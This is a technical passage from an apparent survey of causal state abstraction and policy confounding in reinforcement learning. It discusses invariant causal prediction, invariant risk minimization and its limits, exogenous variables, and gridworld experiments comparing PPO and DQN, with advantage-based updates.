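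An encoder that keeps the ancestors and the wallpaper is still Markov in each kitchen taken alone. In her revised account of the theorem, Lyle therefore requires the environments to agree with one another. If $x_1$ comes from environment $e_1$, $x_2$ comes from $e_2$ and the encoder merges them, then they must have the same reward and, for every merged group $\bar{x}'$,

$$\sum_{x' \in \bar{x}'} P_{e_1}(x' \mid x_1,a) = \sum_{x' \in \bar{x}'} P_{e_2}(x' \mid x_2,a).$$

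This excludes the wallpaper, provided that it behaves differently in at least two of the environments.

### Finding the ancestors

The theorem takes the causal graph as given. To find the ancestors from data, Zhang and colleagues use invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016. This method relies on the relation between a variable and its direct causes staying the same when something else in the system changes.

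Suppose a robot decides which garden beds to water. Watering earns a reward for 80% of dry beds and 20% of moist ones, and half of the beds are dry. A gardener who has read the weather forecast puts flags on the beds she thinks need water. She judges which beds need water more accurately in garden A than in garden B.

| Feature used to predict the reward | Correct in A | Correct in B | Correct overall |
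|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flag | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A robot that can use only one feature and trains on the pooled data from the first two gardens will choose the flag. Invariant causal prediction rejects the flag because its relation to the reward changes between the gardens. If children then move the flags around at random in a third garden, the soil still predicts the reward correctly for 80% of beds, while the flag does so for only 50%.

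However, watering earns a reward in half of the beds in both gardens, so predicting 50% for every bed, without using any features, is also invariant. The standard method keeps only the features that appear in every invariant set, so here it would return nothing. A garden with more dry beds would solve this, because the overall rate would no longer be 50%. Lyle describes an alternative that keeps the largest invariant set. It requires an intervention on every variable that is not an ancestor of the reward, and in this example it correctly returns the soil.

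The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues applies this method repeatedly:

1. Take the reward as the target.
2. Find the target's direct causes, using stored experience in which each step has a label for its environment.
3. Make each newly found variable the next target, and continue until no new variables appear.

The published pseudocode adds each variable to the finished set as soon as it finds the variable, so it would never search for that variable's causes. The accompanying text makes clear that the search should continue.

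They test the algorithm on three variables that change as follows:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \varepsilon_3.$$

The reward is a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $x_3$ is a noisy copy of the previous value of $x_2$. After training in three environments with different noise, the algorithm kept $x_1$ and $x_2$. Zhang and colleagues fitted one linear predictor to these two variables and another to all three, then tested both with $x_3$ fixed at new values. The predictor without $x_3$ made no error, while the other's error grew with $x_3$. Even a weight of 0.01 on $x_3$ changes the prediction by 10 when $x_3$ is 1,000. Since the agent observes $x_2$ exactly, unlimited data would reduce that weight to zero. The example therefore illustrates an error from limited data, not the harder case in which a proxy predicts better than a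 noisy measurement of the cause.

The method requires a lot of computation because it searches through subsets of the variables, and each added variable doubles the number of subsets. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and 30 have about a billion. The method also assumes linear relations. It divides the permitted error rate among the repeated searches, so with 20 variables and an overall rate of 5%, the rate for each search is 0.25%.

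Identifying the causes also depends on how the training environments differ. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an irrelevant variable is constant in all the training environments. An abstraction that keeps this variable is Markov in all of them, but can fail in a new environment where the variable changes. Identifying the causes may also require interventions on the causes themselves, which the block MDP's assumptions rule out. Lyle resolves this by allowing such interventions in some training environments but not in the test environments. The agent can use all the training environments to identify the variables, and then learn its values only in those that share the same dynamics.

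Even training in many suitable environments does not remove policy confounding. If the T-maze agent repeats its usual routes in a hundred mazes with different wallpaper, its location predicts the reward equally well in all of them.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Camera images don't come as a list of meaningful variables. For such observations, Zhang and colleagues train an encoder whose output helps to predict rewards and next observations. They add a classifier that learns to identify the environment from the encoder's output, and they train the encoder to make this as hard as possible. This should remove details specific to one environment. Their theory for learned encoders is a bound on the error in the value of a policy $\pi$:

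$$\big|Q^{\pi}(x,a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(\phi(x),a)\big| \le \frac{J_R^{\infty} + \gamma L J_D^{\infty}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar{Q}^{\pi}$ is the value computed in the learned model, $J_R^{\infty}$ is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, $J_D^{\infty}$ is its largest error in predicting the next encoded state, and $L$ limits how sharply values can change between similar encoded states. The bound is divided by $1-\gamma$ because errors accumulate over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and both errors equal to 0.01, the bound is about 2.

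Both errors are maxima over every possible observation and action, whereas training reduces only the average error on the data. In the example with $s$ and $w$, a model that reads only $w$ predicts every training reward correctly. But for the combination (0,1), it predicts 1 for the action that earns 0, so $J_R^{\infty} = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then at least 100, which is also the largest return that the agent could earn, so the bound guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that the relevant sample size is the total number of samples across all training environments, not the number of environments. More samples reduce the average error on the kinds of observation that the agent has seen, but they do not limit the error on combinations that never occur.

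Another of their bounds covers a new environment directly. It limits the average error of the learned dynamics there to

$$\delta + 2L\,W_1,$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the training environment, $L$ now limits how sharply the dynamics can change, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the encoded states that occur in the two environments. The distance alone can mislead. If half of the walls are painted each colour in both environments, an encoder that reads only $w$ produces the same distribution in both, and $W_1$ is zero even though the colour has lost its connection to $s$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the encoder already maps both environments to the same underlying process. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are difficult to guarantee in practice.

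### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and co-authors applied the idea of invariance to learned features in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their method looks for an encoder $\phi$ such that a single linear predictor $v$ on top of it is the best one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\phi,v} \sum_e \ell_e(v,\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \in \arg\min_{u}\, \ell_e(u,\phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

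where $\ell_e$ is the average prediction error in environment $e$. An encoder that outputs only the flag fails this condition, because the best predictor would trust the flag more in garden A than in garden B. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the method adds a penalty for violating it.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when this method works. In its model, a label $y$ is 1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to $y$ in every environment. The others, called environmental features, have averages $y\mu_e$ that depend on the environment $e$. Even with unlimited data, a linear encoder is certain to ignore the environmental features only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the solution relies on them.

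Suppose, for example, that two environmental features have equal noise, and that their averages are $(2y, y)$ in one environment and $(y, 2y)$ in another. Each feature alone changes its relation to $y$, but their sum has an average of $3y$ in both environments, so the method accepts the sum as invariant. In a new environment with averages $(-y, -2y)$, the sum has an average of $-3y$ and predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages $(y, y)$ would have exposed the problem, because the sum there has an average of only $2y$, and no other combination of the two features has the same average in all three environments. Images can contain thousands of such features, which would require thousands of environments.

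The result for nonlinear encoders is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that satisfies the penalized objective almost perfectly and behaves almost exactly like the correct predictor on the training distribution. In sufficiently different environments, it relies on the environmental features for nearly every input. If the relation between those features and the label is reversed in these environments, its accuracy is close to zero. The results extend to several proposed alternatives to this objective.

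*Invariant Risk Minimization* had anticipated part of this criticism. Its guarantee for linear encoders requires a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters in the encoder. The paper calls this guarantee pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments. Its explanation is that, in some problems, only the causal features can have the same relation to the target in two different environments. It gives no guarantee for nonlinear encoders.

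The nonlinear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues also shows only that a bad predictor exists, not that training would find it. Still, a method that can't rule out such a predictor offers no assurance in environments unlike the training ones, where assurance is needed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that a problem can have several invariant predictors, and that the one that does best on the training environments may do poorly on new ones. Lyle, who still favours the principle of invariance, reports that the method needs extensive tuning and often fails to capture the invariances that motivated it.

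### Agents that make their own interventions

Someone usually has to build the different environments, but an agent can sometimes create the variation itself. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, train an agent to look for mistakes in a causal model of its environment. The model is linear and uses features that the researchers designed by hand. To test whether high values of one feature really lead to high values of another, they reward the agent for making the first as high as possible and the second as low as possible. They then refit the model to the new data and repeat the process. The graph they are looking for is the one with the smallest prediction error under the worst policy:

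$$G^{\star} = \arg\min_G \max_{\pi} L_{\pi}(G).$$

One example in the paper has two states, B and C, that lead to a reward. Feature $f_1$ is on in both but fails to come on with probability $p$. Feature $f_2$ is always on in C and always off in B. The agent has to choose the same action many times in a row to reach B, while C is one step away. If the path to B has 10 steps and $p = 0.1$, an agent that acts at random reaches B roughly once in a thousand episodes. In its data, $f_2$ predicts the reward almost perfectly and $f_1$ is wrong 10% of the time, and collecting more data the same way doesn't change this. A policy that always heads for B makes $f_2$ wrong every time, so the definition above selects $f_1$.

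This works only if the agent can reach a state in which the correlation fails. Volodin and colleagues compare it to someone who predicts sunrise from a rooster's crowing and then moves out of earshot. In the example where $w = s$ at every step, the agent can't reach such a state, and all policies produce the same two combinations.

Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat different policies within a single task as the environments for invariant causal prediction. They look for the causes of each state variable separately, assuming that the variables' next values are independent given the current state and action. In one example, three variables each depend only on their own previous value and range from −10 to 10. The variables have 9,261 combined states, but a model that uses this structure only has to learn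 how each variable changes from each of its 21 values, and can then predict combinations that were not in its training data.

Their guarantee needs broad data. The error in the optimal values is proportional to $\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ bounds the ratio of how often any policy could visit a state and action to how often that pair appears in the training data. If some policy can reach a state that never appears in the data, no finite $C$ exists. Data from the trained T-maze agent have this problem because the agent never stands on the top path after a purple signal.

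### Variables outside the agent's control

Another way to remove distractors is to identify which variables the agent's actions can affect. Variables that evolve independently of the actions are called exogenous, and the others are endogenous. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Dietterich, Trimponias and co-authors, covers problems in which the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and an endogenous part. The exogenous part adds the same expected amount to the return under every policy, so a policy that is optimal for the endogenous part alone is optimal for the whole problem.

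Removing the exogenous part also makes accidental correlations less likely. Suppose one action earns 1 more than another, but the weather adds a random bonus with a standard deviation of 10. An agent would have to try each action about 800 times before the difference was twice its standard error. With fewer tries, the worse action can easily look better because the agent happened to take it on sunny days.

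*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), by Efroni and co-authors, assumes that the reward depends only on a small number of endogenous variables. The exogenous variables can be numerous and follow complicated patterns over time.

One technique for finding the endogenous part is inverse dynamics, which trains an encoder to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Let $s$ be the endogenous part of an observation $x$ and $\xi$ the exogenous part. By Bayes' rule,

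$$P(a \mid x,x') = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,P(\xi' \mid \xi)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\,P(s' \mid s,b)\,P(\xi' \mid \xi)}.$$

The factor $P(\xi' \mid \xi)$ cancels, so the exogenous part doesn't help predict the action and the encoder doesn't need to keep it. This holds only if the policy ignores $\xi$. If a car brakes whenever it passes a red billboard, the billboard predicts the braking and the encoder will keep it.

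An encoder trained to predict the action between consecutive observations can also merge too many states. In a long corridor where each action moves the agent one cell left or right, the encoder could number the cells 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The change in number always reveals the action, yet the encoder merges the goal with cells three steps away. Predicting the first action from observations three steps apart solves this, because the encoder then has to distinguish the cell three to the left from the cell three to the right. Efroni and co-authors have worked with inverse models that span several steps.

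Some uncontrollable variables do affect the reward, and whether the agent needs them depends on how. Consider a self-driving taxi:

| Variable | Ancestor of the reward | Affected by actions | Needed to choose actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the taxi | yes | yes | yes |
| Traffic light | yes | no | yes |
| Weather that sets a daily bonus | yes | no | no |
| Radio station | no | yes | no |
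| Billboard | no | no | no |

The traffic light determines whether driving on earns a fare or a fine, so the reward isn't a sum of separate parts and the taxi has to observe the light. An encoder that keeps only what actions affect would discard the light. The formal definition of Efroni and co-authors avoids this error because it requires only that actions can *potentially* affect the endogenous variables, so a designer could count the light as endogenous. But inverse dynamics wouldn't find the light. Keeping the ancestors of the reward is safer, but it also means keeping the weather, because a Markov representation must predict the bonus, which depends on the weather.

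### Causes of a particular outcome

All of these results keep or drop whole variables. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, instead use conditions on a variable's values. They choose a property, such as whether an electric taxi will run out of battery, and compute how likely each state is to lead to it. A cause is then a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a state belongs to a chosen group, such as the low-risk states. One example is being at the charging station with at least one unit of charge. They merge states that satisfy the same causes. Whether the taxi has a passenger doesn't affect whether it runs out of battery, and often the exact charge doesn't either.

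They prove that this never produces more groups than dropping the irrelevant variables entirely. They also compare ways to calculate values after merging. Averaging the transition probabilities within a group can make the values too high or too low, as it did for the four merged rooms in the first section. Recording the range of each probability gives reliable upper and lower bounds, as does treating the choice of the true state within each group as an opponent's move.

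Schmidt and colleagues calculate the causes from a complete model of the problem, which they have to solve first. Their method therefore avoids errors from too little data, but the ambiguity between $s$ and $w$ can remain. A cause has to guarantee the outcome only in valid states, and one of their options is to define the valid states as the reachable ones. If only (0,0) and (1,1) are reachable and the outcome occurs in (1,1), then $s = 1$ and $w = 1$ are both minimal sufficient conditions, so both are causes. If the unreachable states (0,1) and (1,0) also counted as valid, $w = 1$ would no longer be a cause. Even with a perfect model, separating a cause from its proxy therefore requires considering situations that don't normally arise.

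### Whether robust agents must learn causal models

The results above describe causal knowledge that is sufficient for coping with changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether it is also necessary. They show that if an agent acts optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment, we can reconstruct from its choices the causal graph and the probabilities for all the ancestors of its utility, which plays the role of the reward. The theorem has several conditions:

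- The changes include every local intervention, which alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions.
- We have the agent's optimal policy for each change, as if the agent knew which change had taken place.
- The agent makes a single decision that doesn't influence the environment variables on which its utility depends.
- The best policy differs between at least some versions of the environment.
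- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes only the variance of the utility and never its average.

As a simple example of the reconstruction, suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether $Y$ is 0 or 1, and we want to know $\theta = P(Y=1)$. We tell the agent that we will set $Y$ to 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise leave it alone. The agent should guess 1 as long as $(1-p)\theta > 1/2$. If it switches to guessing 0 at $p = 0.375$, then $\theta = 0.8$. We can repeat this with another variable $X$ held at 0 and then at 1 to learn whether $X$ affects $Y$.

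Agents that are only nearly optimal reveal an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. When an agent's loss of utility is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to that loss. Richens and Everitt also prove, conversely, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under such changes.

The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces a causal model. An agent that reads only the wall colour can be optimal in its training environment, but it fails the theorem's conditions as soon as someone repaints the wall. "Learned" here means only that we can recover the model from the agent's policies; the model needn't exist as a separate component inside the agent. The theorem also assumes that the decision can't influence the environment, which excludes ordinary MDPs, where actions affect later rewards through the state.

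An agent also doesn't need a full causal model to ignore a distractor. An agent that reads $s$ directly chooses correctly however the walls are painted, without knowing what determines $s$. This is consistent with the theorem, because its fourth condition rules out environments like this one, where the best policy as a function of $s$ is the same in every version. The same is true of block MDPs, where each observation reveals the hidden state and one policy is optimal throughout the family. An agent needs to know the causes when it has to infer something it can't observe and the right inference depends on what has changed.

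## Gridworld experiments in which the true cause is known

The theory shows which features an agent could ignore without losing reward, but not whether trained agents ignore them. Small mazes are good for testing this because the designer knows exactly which variables the task depends on and can force the agent onto a path where a proxy fails. Suau and colleagues trained agents in three such mazes.

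### Three mazes and a forced change of path

| Maze | Variables the task needs | Enough on the usual path | Change for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | initial signal, location | location | ice in the middle slides the agent onto the other path |
| Key2Door | whether the agent has the key, location | location | the agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | column, row | column | a sign forces the agent into the other row |

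The Frozen T-Maze is the maze with green and purple signals from the theory of policy confounding. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key near the left end of a corridor and opens a door at the right end. It can't see whether it has the key, so it has to infer this from the locations it remembers. Every training episode starts near the key, so an agent that takes the shortest route always has the key by the time it approaches the door.

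In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid with two rows. It observes seven bits for the column and one for the row, which give the full state, so it needs no memory. The best route stays in the top row, where the row bit never changes. An agent can therefore learn to ignore this bit even though no other feature indicates the row.

The evaluations alter the mazes only to push the agent onto paths that it could have taken during training.

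Suau and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the deep Q-network (DQN). PPO is on-policy and improves its policy in small steps. DQN is off-policy, estimates the value of each action, and uses a replay buffer. Both used small neural networks, and the input included a stack of past observations in the mazes that require memory. The results are averages over 10 runs with different random seeds.

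In all three mazes, PPO's returns in the training maze and the evaluation variant both rose at first, but the evaluation return fell once the agent had settled on one route. DQN performed optimally in both versions of each maze, and still did so long after its policy had converged.

The early rise shows that the PPO agents learned to handle the other paths, and that their final result was poor because further training undid this learning. A developer who could test the agents only in the training maze would have no reason to stop training at the better agent.

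But PPO and DQN differ in more than their data. PPO adjusts action probabilities directly, while DQN estimates values, so comparing them isn't enough to show that older data protected DQN. To test that, Suau and colleagues changed the size of DQN's replay buffer without changing the algorithm.

### Old experience and random actions

When a standard replay buffer is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one. Suau and colleagues ran DQN in the T-maze with buffers of 100,000 and 10,000 experiences. With the smaller buffer, the return on the ice fell after the early exploration phase, as it had with PPO. Buffer size also affected DQN's performance in the other two mazes.

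The exploration schedule can explain this result. DQN began by acting entirely at random and reduced its rate of random actions to zero over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, a buffer of 10,000 contains nothing from that period. A buffer of 100,000 discards nothing before step 100,000, when a fifth of its contents still dates from the exploration phase. The large buffer may therefore only have postponed the problem, since with the same settings it would eventually fill up with experience from one policy too. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that buffers can't grow without limit and suggest research into better rules for choosing which experiences to keep.

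The other remedy is to keep producing varied experience. When DQN kept choosing a random action 10% of the time, it handled the ice even with the small buffer. PPO's rate of exploration is hard to fix because its randomness comes from an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Suau and colleagues therefore changed the maze itself so that it replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. With this change, PPO's return on the ice no longer fell after the agent had converged.

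Added randomness also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. Suau and colleagues say only that random noise is sometimes too weak to remove a spurious correlation, but the corridor's layout suggests that the noise rarely takes the agent to location 6 without the key. In the version of Key2Door in Suau's *Breaking Habits*, the agent can move only left or right and starts at location 2. The published probabilities match a key at location 1. Suppose the agent always chooses the better move, but a random move replaces its choice 20% of the time. Half of those random moves are correct by chance, so it goes the wrong way on 10% of its steps. To reach location 6 without the key, it has to drift four cells to the right before stepping one cell left of the start, which happens in about one episode in 7,400 by the standard formula for random walks.

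In Diversion, one wrong step puts the agent in the bottom row, and in the T-maze two steps are enough to change paths. Noise therefore helps when it often leads to states where the proxy fails, and the designer has to know something about the maze to judge whether it will. Starting some training episodes near the door without the key would produce the missing situation every time, but only a designer who already suspected the problem would think to do this.

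Noise in the agent's actions can also do harm. An agent walking beside a cliff should keep further from the edge if its steps are unreliable, so with enough noise the best policy is no longer the one the designer wanted. Outside a simulator, random actions may be unsafe.

### Swapping the signal

A lower return on the ice doesn't prove that the agent had stopped using the signal, because the slip itself might have confused it. Suau and colleagues therefore tested the policy directly, without any ice. For each cell of the T-maze, they took the stack of observations that the agent would receive there, changed the signal in it from green to purple and left everything else alone. They then compared the action probabilities before and after the change, using the KL divergence:

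$$D = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h')},$$

where $h$ is the original stack and $h'$ is the altered one. If the signal has no effect on the action, $D$ is zero. If there are two actions and the swap changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, $D$ is about 1.76.

In an untrained PPO agent, the swap made almost no difference anywhere; divergences were around one millionth. After 10,000 training steps, it had a large effect in the top right cell. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000. Over the same period, the signal became more and more important in the starting cell, where the agent chooses its path.

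The results of this single-feature test match the rise and fall of the return on the ice. The network first learned to use the remembered signal near the goals and later stopped using it. A zero doesn't always indicate a fault, because a perfect agent would also score zero in cells where it should move right whichever signal it received. The top right cell is informative because the correct move there depends on the signal.

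The test also examines only the policy's output. Earlier layers of the network might still encode the signal after the action probabilities stop depending on it. This would matter for repairing the policy, because it should be easier to train a network to use information it still encodes than to make it encode that information again.

### Advantages instead of raw values

The original experiments seemed to show that on-policy data was the main danger. Suau later found that PPO could do well in the same evaluations without a replay buffer, depending on how it weights its samples.

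PPO belongs to a family of algorithms that follow the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\; Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In practice, the algorithm samples some actions and makes each one more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, the average value $V^{\pi}(s)$ of the state. The difference is called the advantage. If an action leads to a return of 1 in a state where the average is 0.99, its advantage is only 0.01.

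The usual reason for subtracting a baseline is to reduce noise. Suau argues that it also counteracts policy confounding. If the agent's representation $\phi$ merges several states, its value estimate is an average over the whole group, and the advantage becomes

$$A_{\phi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(\phi(s)).$$

Let $P$ be the frequency of the pair $(s,a)$ among all the state-action pairs in the group, and let $\tilde{Q}$ be the average value of the other pairs. The group's average value is then

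$$V^{\pi}(\phi(s)) = P\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) + (1-P)\,\tilde{Q},$$

and substituting this into the definition of the advantage gives

$$A_{\phi}(s,a) = (1-P)\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big).$$

Suau concludes that the advantage reduces the weight of pairs the policy visits often and increases the weight of rare ones. The derivation assumes that the learner estimates $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ at least partly from actual returns, which can differ between merged states. The identity would not hold in this form if the $Q$-values also came from a network that had merged the states.

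His example uses a version of the Key2Door maze in which the agent can see whether it has the key, but it assumes a representation that keeps only the agent's location. Under a random policy, the agent has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6, next to the door. Opening the door earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Situation at location 6 | Share of visits | Q-value | Advantage |
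|---|---|---|---|
| key, move right | 41.6% | 1 | 0.305 |
| key, move left | 41.6% | 0.662 | −0.033 |
| no key, move right | 8.4% | 0 | −0.695 |
| no key, move left | 8.4% | 0.038 | −0.657 |

The average of the Q-values, weighted by the shares, is 0.695. Subtracting it from each Q-value gives the last column, and the identity gives the same results. For example, for moving right with the key, $1-P$ is 0.584 and the other three pairs have an average value of 0.477, so the advantage is $0.584 \times (1 - 0.477) = 0.305$.

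The contrast grows as the policy improves. When the agent takes the better action 90% of the time, moving right has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, while the Q-values of these two moves are still 1 and 0.

Suau trained PPO in the three mazes with raw Q-values and with advantages, again using 10 seeds. The agents trained on advantages performed well in both the training mazes and the variants, while those trained on raw Q-values performed poorly in the variants. REINFORCE, a much simpler policy-gradient algorithm, gave similar results.

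Single-feature tests agreed with the returns. After 100,000 steps in the T-maze, the agent trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal except at the start, while the agent trained on advantages used it throughout the maze. After 10,000 steps in Diversion, the Q-value agent ignored the row bit, but the advantage agent still used it.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it uses advantages by default. Suau hypothesizes that it failed because most implementations of PPO normalize the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. When he compared PPO with and without normalization in Key2Door, the agents with normalization did badly in the evaluation variant.

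If he is right, on-policy data makes an agent vulnerable but isn't enough to make it fail. The comparison within his own experiments is better evidence for this than a comparison between the two papers, because their set-ups differ. His PPO learning rate was four times the original, his T-maze step penalty was a tenth of the original, and his Key2Door agent could see whether it had the key.

### What the advantage might be doing

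The identity explains less than it seems to, because it holds for any weighted average: the gap between an item and the group's average equals the gap between that item and the average of the others, multiplied by one minus the item's weight. In the table, $1-P$ varies only between 0.584 and 0.916, while the size of the advantage varies between 0.033 and 0.695, so most of the variation in advantage comes from the difference in values and not from how rare a pair is. If a group contained thousands of pairs, all of them rare, $1-P$ would be close to 1 for every pair and would hardly change their relative weights.

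Subtracting a baseline also leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

In the table, moving right and moving left both have large negative advantages when the agent doesn't have the key. These advantages differ by 0.038, the same as the difference between the Q-values. With the key, the difference is 0.338 in both columns. On average, then, the agent learns the same thing from both methods about which move is better.

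Suau accepts this and attributes the effect to finite samples. A small batch may contain only one of the merged states, or only one of the two actions. Suppose it contains a single visit to location 6 without the key, on which the agent moved right. With the raw Q-value, which is 0, this failure has no effect on the policy. With the advantage, which is −0.695, the agent becomes less likely to move right, as it should. But if the agent had moved left, the advantage of −0.657 would have made that move less likely by almost as much, even though it was the better one.

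A large negative advantage is therefore weak evidence about which action is right. It mainly discourages whatever the agent has just done, whereas a positive Q-value encourages it. Suau cites Chung and co-authors, who found that some baselines make policies commit too early. On this account, an agent trained on raw Q-values settles on one course of action, which narrows its data, and the next updates reinforce the same course.

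Another possibility is that advantages work mostly by preventing forgetting, not by amplifying rare samples. This fits the signal-swap results. Late in training, the agent has the key and moves right on almost every visit to location 6. It has nothing left to learn from these routine visits, yet each still has a weight of 1 with raw Q-values, compared with 0.006 with advantages. A long series of strong updates on routine visits could overwrite what the network had learned about visits without the key, while smaller updates would leave it in place.

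If the finite-sample account is correct, larger batches should help agents trained on raw Q-values. They did in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-maze. The T-maze result is still consistent with the account, because a larger batch can't include states that the policy no longer visits. Suau notes that a nearly deterministic policy could require an infeasible number of samples.

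The result on normalization is harder to reconcile with his interpretation. Normalization preserves the advantages' relative distances from the batch mean, so it can't remove a difference in relative weight between rare and frequent pairs in the same batch. It does remove the advantages' absolute scale. In a batch of visits to location 6 with the key, under the policy that takes the better action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.044, and their standard deviation is 0.015. Dividing by this makes them about 67 times as large, so the updates no longer shrink as the policy settles. This again fits the idea that small late updates protect what the agent learned earlier.

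Normalizing the advantages also weakens the entropy bonus relative to them, which may matter just as much. Suau's agents received this bonus with a fixed coefficient of 0.01. If normalization makes the advantages 67 times larger, the pressure to keep the action probabilities spread out is 67 times weaker by comparison. Agents trained without normalization could therefore behave more randomly, and more random behaviour protects against policy confounding for reasons unrelated to the identity.

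The T-maze results also suggest this. Suau observed that the Q-value agent ended up always taking the top path after a green signal and the bottom path after a purple one. The advantage agent kept using several of the equally short routes, so it still needed the signal wherever those routes overlapped. It may therefore have kept using the signal because its paths varied, and the baseline may have helped only by keeping them varied.

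Key2Door partly tests whether varied paths explain the better results of agents trained on advantages. Its corridor has only one shortest route, and modest randomness almost never brings the agent to the door without the key. The agents trained on advantages still did better in the evaluation, so varied paths are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training both kinds of agent at the same fixed level of randomness, or comparing their updates on identical data, could separate the possible explanations properly. Suau claims only that the advantage can mitigate policy confounding, not that the resulting representation is guaranteed to be causal.

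### Updating a policy and its representation together

The agents in these mazes go wrong after settling on a policy. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study what can go wrong when an agent changes its policy while its representation still fits the old one. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, the study of updates that guarantee the new policy won't be much worse than the old one.

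One danger involves world models, which are learned models of the environment that an agent can use for planning. Suppose the current policy almost never takes an action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. Errors in that region hardly affect the model's average accuracy, so the model might predict a reward of 20 there. An agent that plans with this model will then head for that region.

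The other danger arises even without planning. In their example, the agent moves from a first state to state $s_2$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to state $s_3$ with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/4. The representation merges $s_2$ and $s_3$. The current policy nearly always takes action $a_1$ in both, which makes their values almost equal, so merging them looks reasonable. But action $a_2$ pays $+2$ in $s_2$ and $-2/\varepsilon$ in $s_3$. If the agent discovers the $+2$ and switches to always taking $a_2$, its expected reward before discounting is

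$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 2 + \varepsilon \cdot \left(-\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right) = -2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $a_2$ gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its average reward is −0.2. After ten tries, an agent still has a 35% chance of never having seen the penalty. If it could tell the two states apart, it could take $a_2$ only in $s_2$ and get the reward of 2 without risking the penalty.

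Delgrange and colleagues call this a confounding policy update, by analogy with policy confounding. Here, though, the policy has hidden a difference between two states by avoiding the action that would reveal it, rather than created a correlation between two features. In the earlier example, rooms 1 and 3 look alike to an agent that always goes left for the same reason.

Their remedy has two parts. The first limits how far the policy can change in one update. For every state and action, the ratio of the new probability to the old one has to stay within

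$$2 - C \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \;\le\; C, \qquad 1 < C < 2.$$

If the agent initially takes $a_2$ with probability 0.001 and $C = 1.1$, it needs at least 66 updates before it takes $a_2$ half the time. Delgrange and colleagues prove that if each update is the best one within these limits, the policy improves steadily and converges to the optimum. This result assumes finitely many states and actions, exact advantages, and a starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

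The other part trains the encoder to predict rewards and next encoded states. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, merging $s_2$ and $s_3$ makes it impossible to predict the reward for $a_2$ correctly in both. When the agent takes $a_2$ only once in a thousand visits, the average prediction error is about 0.002 per visit, which puts little pressure on the encoder to separate the states. If the agent took $a_2$ half of the time, the error would be 1.1. If the policy changes gradually, the pressure therefore grows before the change is complete.

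A further theorem bounds the difference between the return that the world model predicts for a new policy and the return the policy really earns:

$$\text{difference} \;\le\; T \cdot \frac{L_R/\gamma + K L_P}{1/D - \gamma}.$$

Here $T$ is the average episode length, $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the average errors in predicting rewards and transitions, $K$ limits how sharply values can change in the model, and $D$ is the largest ratio by which the update increases any probability. Unlike the bounds for block MDPs, this one uses average errors on data from the current policy, and training reduces these errors. Average errors are enough because the new policy must stay close to the old one and so can't suddenly visit very different states.

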